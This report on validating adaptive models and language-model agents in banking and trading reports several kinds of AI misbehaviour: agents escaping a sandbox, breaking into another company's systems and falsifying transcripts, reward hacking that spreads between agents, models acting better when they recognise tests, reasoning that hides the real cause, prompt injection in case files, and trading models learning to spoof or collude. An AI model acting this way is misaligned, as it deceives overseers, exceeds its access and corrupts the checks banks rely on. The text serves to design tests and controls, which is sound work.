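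ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader may not. It expects firms to check the running total of the small orders that an algorithm creates from a large one, which Knight's router failed to do. Two of its suggestions need care with a learning model. It recommends coding hard blocks into the algorithm itself where possible, but a limit inside a program that the firm keeps changing is easier to remove by mistake than one in a separate gate. It also considers updating limits during the day as market conditions change to be good practice. That makes sense for a price collar, but an exposure cap that moves with the market no longer protects against misjudging the market.

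The briefing reasons that trading algorithms should be explainable because compliance staff have a duty to understand in general how they work. That duty is weak grounds for requiring an explanation of every order, and a global explanation would probably satisfy it. The AI Act also does not class trading as a high-risk use, although *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the high-risk category is reviewed annually.

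In the United States, the changes so far have been small. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises advice from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, that firms may need to track the actions of autonomous agents and restrict the agents' access to systems. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a separate rule on order prices, and Morrison Foerster (2026) report that this would require conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5. The 2011 text of Rule 15c3-5 refers to the price rule only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of trading venues, so the proposal would probably leave the limits unchanged.

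### Backtesting a forecast of risk

A bank tests a VaR model by comparing each day's forecast with the desk's actual gain or loss. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test that counts exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. Under the original scheme, a bank multiplied its VaR by 3 to calculate the capital it had to hold. Five exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.4, and ten raised it to 4.

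If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability p of producing one, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = [250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

In a sound 99% model, the probability p that a loss exceeds the forecast is 0.01. If the model's true coverage is 98%, p is 0.02, so losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should.

| Exceptions | Zone | Sound model | Model with 98% coverage |
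|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A sound model reaches five exceptions in about one year in nine, while the faulty one stays in the green zone in more than two years out of five. More data would separate them better. With 1,000 days of data and an alarm at 15 exceptions, the bank would wrongly suspect the sound model about 8% of the time and miss the faulty one about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and an adaptive model will change in that time.

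The test becomes even harder to interpret if the model changes within the 250 days. Suppose a model is sound for 200 days, and then a bad update raises the daily chance of an exception from 1% to 5%. After another 50 days, the expected total is only 4.5 exceptions, because the count still includes the old version's 200 days, and the model has a 53% chance of still being green. If the bank restarted the count at the update and set an alarm at two exceptions in 50 days, it would catch the fault 72% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 9% for a sound model.

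Weekly updates make even this impossible. Each version is in use for five trading days, and one with the same fault has a 77% chance of producing no exceptions in that time. The yearly count then tests how the bank produces versions rather than any particular version. To judge a single version, the bank has to run it on past days that it did not train on, or compare its forecasts with those of a fixed model each day. It can also test the loss that the desk should exceed on one day in 20, which gives five times as many exceptions to count. However, a model that estimates this loss correctly can still be wrong about more extreme losses.

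Exceptions also tend to cluster. At six large American banks, exceptions to the VaR forecasts were rare overall but came close together, particularly during the market crisis of 1998 (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002). A simple model that tracked recent volatility in the banks' own trading results adjusted better than their elaborate models, which supports letting risk forecasts adapt. The bank should look at when exceptions occurred as well as how many there were, because four in one week mean something different from four spread over a year.

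### Teaching a trader to respect limits

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, receives a reward such as profit, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as the size of the position, and a budget d for it:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ × (cost − d) from the reward and raises λ while the average cost exceeds the budget, d. The penalty for breaking the constraint therefore grows until the model stops breaking it.

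The constraint holds only on average, though. With a budget of £2 million, a model could hold £1 million on 19 days and £15 million on the twentieth. Its average would be £1.7 million, which is within budget, but it would break a £10 million cap about once a month. The average also comes from training, and live markets may differ.

Shielding controls individual actions. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), who introduced the term, place a checker between the learner and its environment. The checker uses a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment responds, and it replaces any action that could lead to a violation. In their tests on games and simple control tasks, the learners followed the rules during and after training, and often learned faster. On a trading desk, a shield would check the model's orders even while it trains. It can guarantee that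 an order stays within a size limit, because the firm controls order size, but it can't guarantee a maximum loss, because prices may jump overnight when nobody can sell.

A learner can also come to depend on its shield. If blocked orders carry no penalty, it may learn to submit the maximum order every time, which the shield then cuts down. Raising the limit then immediately produces a larger position. The firm can discourage this by penalising blocked orders during training and counting them in live use.

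Trading experiments so far are encouraging but small. Spooner and colleagues (2018) trained a model to act as a market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. When they reduced its reward for gains on the shares it held but kept the full penalty for losses, it held fewer shares and outperformed simple benchmark strategies on historical data. Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker against an adversary that could change market conditions to hurt it. The model learned to avoid risk without an explicit penalty for it, and performed better in conditions that differed from its training. Neither method sets a hard limit on the size of the model's position.

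Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, studied a limit that is harder to write down, the ban on spoofing. Spoofing is the illegal practice of placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about demand. A cap on order size would not prevent it, because every order in a spoofing scheme can be small enough to pass. Byrd first trained a model to recognise when a hand-written trading program was spoofing in a simulated market. A learning trader rewarded only for profit then replaced that program and learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd used the recogniser to reduce the trader's reward and change its actions, the trader stayed profitable but earned less than it could have by spoofing. The recogniser had learned from only one hand-written spoofer, so it might miss other kinds of manipulation.

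### Simulating a market that reacts

Replaying old prices is a poor test for a trading model whose orders move prices. If the model buys £50 million of a thinly traded share in a replay, the purchase doesn't change the recorded price, so the model seems to have bought cheaply. A market simulator instead includes artificial traders that respond to the model's orders.

ABIDES, developed by Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, can run tens of thousands of simulated traders, who exchange messages with a simulated stock exchange and experience realistic delays. Balch and colleagues (2019) compared this approach with replay and found that replay uses real data but hardly responds to the model, while the simulated market responds in ways that may or may not be realistic. Developers therefore check whether simulated prices have known features of real ones, such as frequent extreme moves and alternating calm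 and turbulent periods. A simulator can pass these checks and still be wrong about how rivals would react to a particular strategy, so a firm should try several different populations of traders before relying on a result.

### When every firm's model passes

A model that behaves well alone can cause harm when it interacts with others. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning algorithms setting prices in a simulated product market consistently learned to charge above competitive prices. If one cut its price, the others responded by cutting theirs for a while, then returned to the higher price. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

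Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found something similar in simulated trading. Several learning traders with private information about an asset's value traded less aggressively than they would have under competition, which kept prices from revealing the information and earned them larger profits. In some conditions, the traders learned to punish any rival whose heavy trading showed in the price. In others, they all learned from a few unlucky results early in training that aggressive trading was bad, and they never tried it again. The market became less efficient in both cases.

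A validator testing any one of these trading models would see small orders, modest positions and steady profits. The model would trigger none of the limits described above, and the validator might even praise it for being cautious.

It is less certain that this happens in real markets. The experiments used a few simple learners in stable conditions, and Calvano's algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) estimated which stations had adopted pricing software and found that margins rose only where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Financial markets have more participants and change faster, which should make such patterns harder to sustain, but some securities have only a few active dealers.

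Models can also trade in the same direction without any advantage to their owners. Suppose ten firms each hold £50 million of the same share, and each firm's model sells everything if the price falls by 3%. In its own simulator, each firm finds that selling £50 million lowers the price by a further 0.5%. If all ten sell at once and the effects add up, the price falls by a further 5%. Something like this may have happened in August 2007, when many quantitative share funds suffered large losses within days while the overall market moved little. Khandani and Lo (2007) argued that one large fund had probably sold quickly, lowering the value of similar portfolios and forcing their owners to sell too. This can happen with strategies that do not learn, but it could become more common if firms train their models on the same data or buy them from the same supplier.

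However, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, put language models through classic laboratory experiments on herding and found that the models followed the crowd less than people did. When told to maximise profit, the models could still be led to herd where that was the best strategy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely.

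A firm can cover part of this gap by running several copies of its model in one simulator, together with imitations of its rivals' strategies, but only an authority can see what all the firms hold. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of control: modules beside each model, controls across the firm, software run by regulators that looks for collusion or instability across firms, and independent audits. The paper illustrates the design with a case of spoofing that emerges among several trading models. The design is still a proposal, and its third layer would require firms to send regulators anonymised data continuously. The paper also envisages regulators using AI agents. If such an agent could halt a firm's trading, a false alarm could disrupt the market too, so the agent would need hard limits and a stop mechanism as much as the models it monitored.

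## Language-model agents in compliance and fraud work

The models discussed so far turn data into a score, a limit or an order. A language-model agent reads documents, chooses which systems to consult and writes up what it finds. American guidance on model risk excludes agents, and the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54 only suggests what examiners may ask about them, so banks must largely decide for themselves how to test agents.

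### What agents do in banks

When a bank's systems raise a money-laundering alert, an agent can fetch the customer's file, look up the people and companies on the other side of the transfers, compare the transfers with the customer's stated business and draft a conclusion for the investigator. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, uses agents this way for alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. The bank told American Banker that the agents halve research time (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). If an alert takes 40 minutes to investigate and 25 of those are research, that would save about 31% of the total time. The bank's figure measures speed, not how often the agents overlook a crime.

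Checking a new customer's identity involves similar work. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Goldman Sachs had spent six months developing agents with Anthropic, including some for vetting new clients. Agents can also draft suspicious-activity reports. Agent payments are at an earlier stage. In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced that an AI agent had made a live payment through the bank's systems in a controlled test.

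People still make most of the final decisions. In the survey that DIGIT reported, few British firms let agents initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. British law also requires a firm to have a nominated officer, a named person who considers each internal report and decides whether there are grounds for suspicion. An agent can draft that report but cannot take over the officer's duty.

Closing an alert is the riskiest step to hand over to an agent. If the agent recommends closing one and a busy investigator agrees without checking, probably nobody will look at the case again, whereas an investigator will read any case the agent recommends reporting to the authorities.

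### Why earlier methods carry over poorly

SHAP can divide a fraud score among 87 features because each feature has a fixed meaning. A case file may contain 20,000 words whose meanings depend on one another. In "the customer did not explain the transfers", the word "not" may well get a high value, but an investigator would learn little from that about why the agent found the transfers suspicious. Treating each document as a feature makes more sense, though to calculate exact values for 12 documents, the validator would have to run the agent on 4,096 different sets of them.

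The agent may also give different answers to the same question. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and switching off this randomness does not always make the answers identical. Horace He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server's calculations varied slightly with the number of other requests it was handling. A bank therefore cannot count on reproducing a decision by running the agent again, and has to store the original output.

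An adaptive fraud model changes when the bank retrains it, but an agent can change when its supplier updates the underlying model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that the model had mainly changed how it responded to the prompt, but the distinction would matter little to a bank whose agent started closing the wrong alerts.

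### Cited evidence and action logs

The easiest explanation to check is a list of the evidence behind each statement. If an agent writes that a customer received £40,000 from a company in Cyprus, it can cite the transaction, and ordinary software can confirm that the transaction exists. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, which tested an agent-like system on synthetic alerts, required such citations. About 98% of the citations were valid, but the evidence supported the system's statements only 88% of the time. When the researchers changed the facts of a case, the decision and its rationale changed coherently in 76% of tests.

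An agent can cite a transaction correctly even if that transaction did not influence its decision. To test for influence, the validator can remove the cited transaction and rerun the case several times, much like the removal test for SHAP. Citations also omit evidence the agent ignored. For example, an agent could justify closing an alert by citing 12 genuine salary payments without mentioning the cash deposits that triggered the alert.

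An action log records every file the agent opened, every search it ran and every tool it used, so an investigator can see that the agent never looked at the cash deposits. The log does not show how the agent interpreted the files it did open.

Separate software should write the log, and the agent should be unable to edit it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) relays METR's findings about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. The agents believed that a scorer would read the transcripts. An agent in a bank might come to believe the same about its case notes.

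### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is appealing as an explanation because an investigator can read it without training. Researchers test whether the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer by changing something that alters the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change.

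Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported the biased answers mentioned the pattern. The others gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A validator can run the same experiment on alerts. For example, the bank could add a note to 200 files saying that a senior colleague sees no problem. If the agent changed its decision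 on 40 of them and cited the note in only ten, its written reasons would omit the real cause in 30 of the 40 cases.

Reviewers still have reason to read an agent's reasoning, because it often reveals misconduct. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of certain cheats, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when they also used the monitor to penalise the agent during training, the agent learned to cheat without writing about it. A bank that tunes an agent until reviewers like its explanations could run into the same problem.

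Hints are also a hard test, because a model can follow one without working anything out. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide their purpose from a monitor when a task was difficult enough to require written reasoning. That is reassuring only while models need to write their reasoning down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Stated reasoning may therefore become a worse explanation as models improve.

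### What interpretability can and cannot do

Interpretability research on language models tries to read a model's internal activity directly. The activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which the model calculates as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate them:

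1. One copy of the model turns a list of numbers into a written description.
2. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

If the numbers can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain information about them. But training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

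A probe is a small classifier that looks for one signal in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits from such results. A probe would be useful to a bank if it could detect an agent that was finishing cases without investigating them.

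Lindsey assessed these methods candidly in an account published on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how a neural network works, but found this difficult and has moved towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate misconduct after the fact, including attempts by models to cover up prohibited actions.

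Google DeepMind's team had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress.

Most banks could not use these tools by themselves. A bank that rents a model over the internet sees the model's text but not its activations, so it depends on the supplier to run the probes and report the results. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can read the activations, but that model may be less capable than the rented one.

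### Testing an agent that clears alerts

No available explanation is reliable enough, so a bank has to depend more on tests of behaviour. The table gives an invented plan for an agent that either closes a money-laundering alert or passes it to an investigator.

| Test | Procedure | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Process 500 old alerts ten times each | The same decision every time on at least 95% of alerts |
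| Planted cases | Mix 300 invented laundering cases with ordinary alerts | The agent closes no more than six, and fewer than investigators do |
| Hidden instructions | Add an instruction to close the alert to 200 suspicious files | No decision changes |
| Tool permissions | Try every forbidden action from the agent's own account | Separate software refuses every attempt |
| Supplier change | Repeat all of the above on the new version | The same marks, with a review of every changed decision |

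Repeated runs show whether the agent makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose two agents each wrongly close 10% of suspicious alerts. The first always fails on the same alerts, while the second has an independent 10% chance of failing on each alert in each run. Running the second agent twice and sending every disagreement to a person would reduce wrong closures to 1%, but the person would have to review an additional 18% of the suspicious alerts. Running the first agent twice would not reduce its wrong closures. Its mistakes are also more dangerous, because a launderer who finds one can exploit it repeatedly.

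Investigators should also process the planted cases, without knowing which they are, to provide a baseline for the agent. If the agent catches 98% and misses six, it has done better than investigators who catch 85%, but worse than investigators who catch them all. Some of the planted cases should be long and dull, with the only sign of laundering on page 40 of a company's accounts.

Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, work because a language model reads commands and data in the same form. A launderer can control some of the text in a case file, such as an invoice or the message attached to a payment, and might use it to claim that the compliance department has already approved the customer. The bank should compare the agent's decisions on each file with and without the added text, since an agent that would have closed the alert anyway has not been deceived.

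A filter that removes suspicious instructions is not enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. It is safer to assume that some instructions will succeed and limit what the agent can do. The alert-clearing agent needs to read case files and write a draft, but not to send messages, change customer records or open files on unrelated customers.

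The bank should also test whether its sandbox is isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly, leaving it connected to the internet, and the models were deliberately run without some of their safeguards. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A bank's agent would have a much tamer task, but the bank could make the same configuration mistake.

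To choose between versions, the bank has to weigh missed reports against false alarms. Assume that it receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 deserve a report:

| | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 6,650 of 9,500 | 8,075 of 9,500 |
| Suspicious alerts closed | 10 of 500 | 25 of 500 |

The bold version saves 1,425 reviews but misses 15 more reports. That is 95 fewer reviews for each additional miss, or about 48 hours of work at 30 minutes a review. A bank might think this worthwhile if investigators spent those hours on better cases, but reporting suspicions is a legal duty, and a supervisor may not accept saved time as an excuse. In live use, the bank would not know either number in the bottom row, so it should have investigators examine a random sample of closed alerts.

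The bank can retest after a supplier's change only if it knows about the change. The contract should let the bank stay on a fixed version and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. To catch unannounced changes, the bank can also send the agent 50 fresh planted cases every week. If the agent normally closes 2% of them wrongly, an alarm set at four wrong closures would go off by chance about once a year. If a change raised the rate to 10%, the first week's test would detect it about 75% of the time.

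Comparing overall accuracy would miss some changes. The old and new versions of an agent could each decide 950 of 1,000 alerts correctly but disagree on 60, with each version right on 30 of those. Someone should read those 60 files, because the new mistakes might all concern one kind of customer.

### Results on compliance tasks

Few results have been published on this kind of work. The system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* outperformed written rules, conventional machine-learning models and simpler uses of a language model on synthetic data. Its F1 score for deciding which alerts to escalate was 0.62. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have missed 38 of every 100 alerts that deserved escalation. Such a system could help an investigator decide which alerts to read first, but it is far from accurate enough to close alerts unsupervised.

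*τ-Knowledge* (2026) tested agents as customer-service staff at a fictional financial company. The agents had to find the relevant rules among about 700 internal documents and change customers' accounts accordingly. The best models of early 2026 completed only about a quarter of the tasks, and success fell sharply when the same agent had to succeed several times in a row. Newer models may do much better. The test is still relevant to compliance work because the agents had to find and apply the company's own rules, which a model cannot have learned in training.

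A compliance benchmark based on investigators' past decisions rewards an agent for repeating the investigators' mistakes. The labels in *Argo-Bench* have the same problem. Testers can avoid it by planting cases, because they already know the correct answers.

### When a model recognises the test

A sandbox result is less informative if the model can tell that it is in a sandbox. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then found the activation pattern that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running. The misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8%, although the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

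A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases when they examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Suppose an agent cuts corners on 8% of the alerts it takes to be real and never on those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the sandbox cases as tests, it will cut corners on only 0.8% of all sandbox cases, a tenth of the live rate. Running more sandbox trials would not correct this error, because the 3/n bound would only make the bank more confident in the wrong number.

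Invented customers with round balances and names like "Test Company 4" make it easy for an agent to recognise a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, reports that replaying real conversations and simulating actual use measure misbehaviour more accurately. A bank can do something similar by running the agent on real alerts in shadow mode and comparing how many documents it opens there with how many it opens in the sandbox. The digest also mentions evidence that models score as safer on benchmarks after training on descriptions of how the tests work, which is a reason for a bank to keep its test cases private. Hard limits on the agent's tools remain useful because they work whether or not the agent thinks it is being watched.

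### Cheating that spreads between agents

Banks may divide a case among several agents, with one collecting documents, another writing the conclusion and a third checking it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows why testing each agent alone could be misleading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass it. They were instructed not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

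When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, where agents read that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Seeing a teammate's cheat had a much larger effect. In the table, the "record" is a shared file showing teammates' earlier work.

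| First group | Second group | First group cheating | Second group cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw an accepted cheat | Saw only honest work | 94% | 4% |
| Saw an accepted cheat | Saw the same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | New problem, after seeing an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | Had none | 44% | 2% |

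Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest teammate warned the others in the team's chat, 20% cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record already labelled it as accepted.

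Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission for other agents to cheat and also shows them how. Changing only the label changed behaviour, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why many agents copied even a rejected cheat, since honest code could never pass the faulty test.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to a bank. Every task was a programming problem with an impossible test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four fifths of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Results also differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even in the networks, where agents cheated on the first problem, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on the second one did.

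But the mechanism could easily exist in a bank. Suppose a quality check approves any closed alert whose notes include a source for the customer's money. One agent writes "savings" without opening a bank statement, and the check approves the case. If other agents can read approved cases as examples, they may learn that this is acceptable. Even if each of ten agents has only an independent 7% chance of taking such a shortcut, there is a 52% chance that at least one will.

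A validator should therefore test the whole team with its shared files, plant an approved shortcut in them and count how many agents copy it. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For a bank, that could mean hiding closed cases from other agents until an investigator has checked them. Starting each alert in a fresh session should also help. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the predecessor had seen an empty record. The gap was much larger within one conversation.

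### The FCA's statement on agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November, sets out what the regulator expects from regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises it. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the agent. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

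The FCA also wants firms to prepare for agents that act for customers. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. In June, two industry leaders had warned that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). The card model, for example, treats a new phone as a sign of fraud, but a customer's agent may pay from a server the bank has never seen. The model could refuse many honest payments until the bank retrained it, and thieves would meanwhile have a reason to pose as agents.

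Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation if their agents provide payment services, give financial advice or arrange credit, even if they call themselves technology providers. The FCA plans a policy sprint on agents for firms, policymakers and technology providers, and will keep assessing agent-based services as they change. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

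The statement fits the FCA's preference for applying existing rules to new technology. It identifies who is accountable but doesn't specify how many planted cases an agent should pass or how often firms should retest it. Firms with good test plans may welcome that freedom. A small firm that buys its agent from a large supplier could struggle to show that it understands the agent's risks, because the supplier controls most of the evidence.

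### Agents that supervise other agents

*The Agentic Regulator* goes much further and proposes four layers of control, from the single model up to outside auditors. It mainly argues that validation before launch cannot cover systems whose behaviour keeps changing. Kurshan and colleagues add that periodic reviews are too slow, so controls should work continuously. The layer beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds.

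These layers would consist of standard modules, such as one for fair-lending rules and another for privacy law. A firm could replace a module when the law changed without altering the main model. Some modules would be fixed rules and others would be agents. The system would also adjust an agent's autonomy, for example by requiring human approval when it deals with customers and allowing more freedom in controlled internal work. Using different kinds of module, run by different organisations, would make it harder for one attack to disable them all.

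One objection is that supervisors do not need a new structure. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. American guidance has also long recommended monitoring after launch as well as validation before it, so the dispute is partly about how fast and how automatic that monitoring should be. Kurshan and colleagues are less convincing on the law. They cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as an example of a rule that requires human review, but the Act's Regulation B requires reasons for a refusal, not human review.

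A supervisory agent would also need testing. It could follow hidden instructions, change when its supplier updated it or make the same mistakes as the agent it supervised, especially if both ran on the same model. Vaid's AI reviewer judged almost every cheat correctly but did not stop other agents from copying what they saw. To contain a bad example, a supervisory module would have to remove it from the shared record or stop the agents from reading it. Vaid leaves open whether removal would work.

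The case for the inner layers is stronger than the case for the outer ones. A bank can already apply fixed rules to its alert-clearing agent. For example, a rule can block the agent from closing an alert if, according to the log, it never opened the transactions that triggered the alert. That check needs no language model, and the bank can test it in an afternoon. A regulator's agents might detect patterns that no single bank can see, but someone would have to be accountable for their mistakes.
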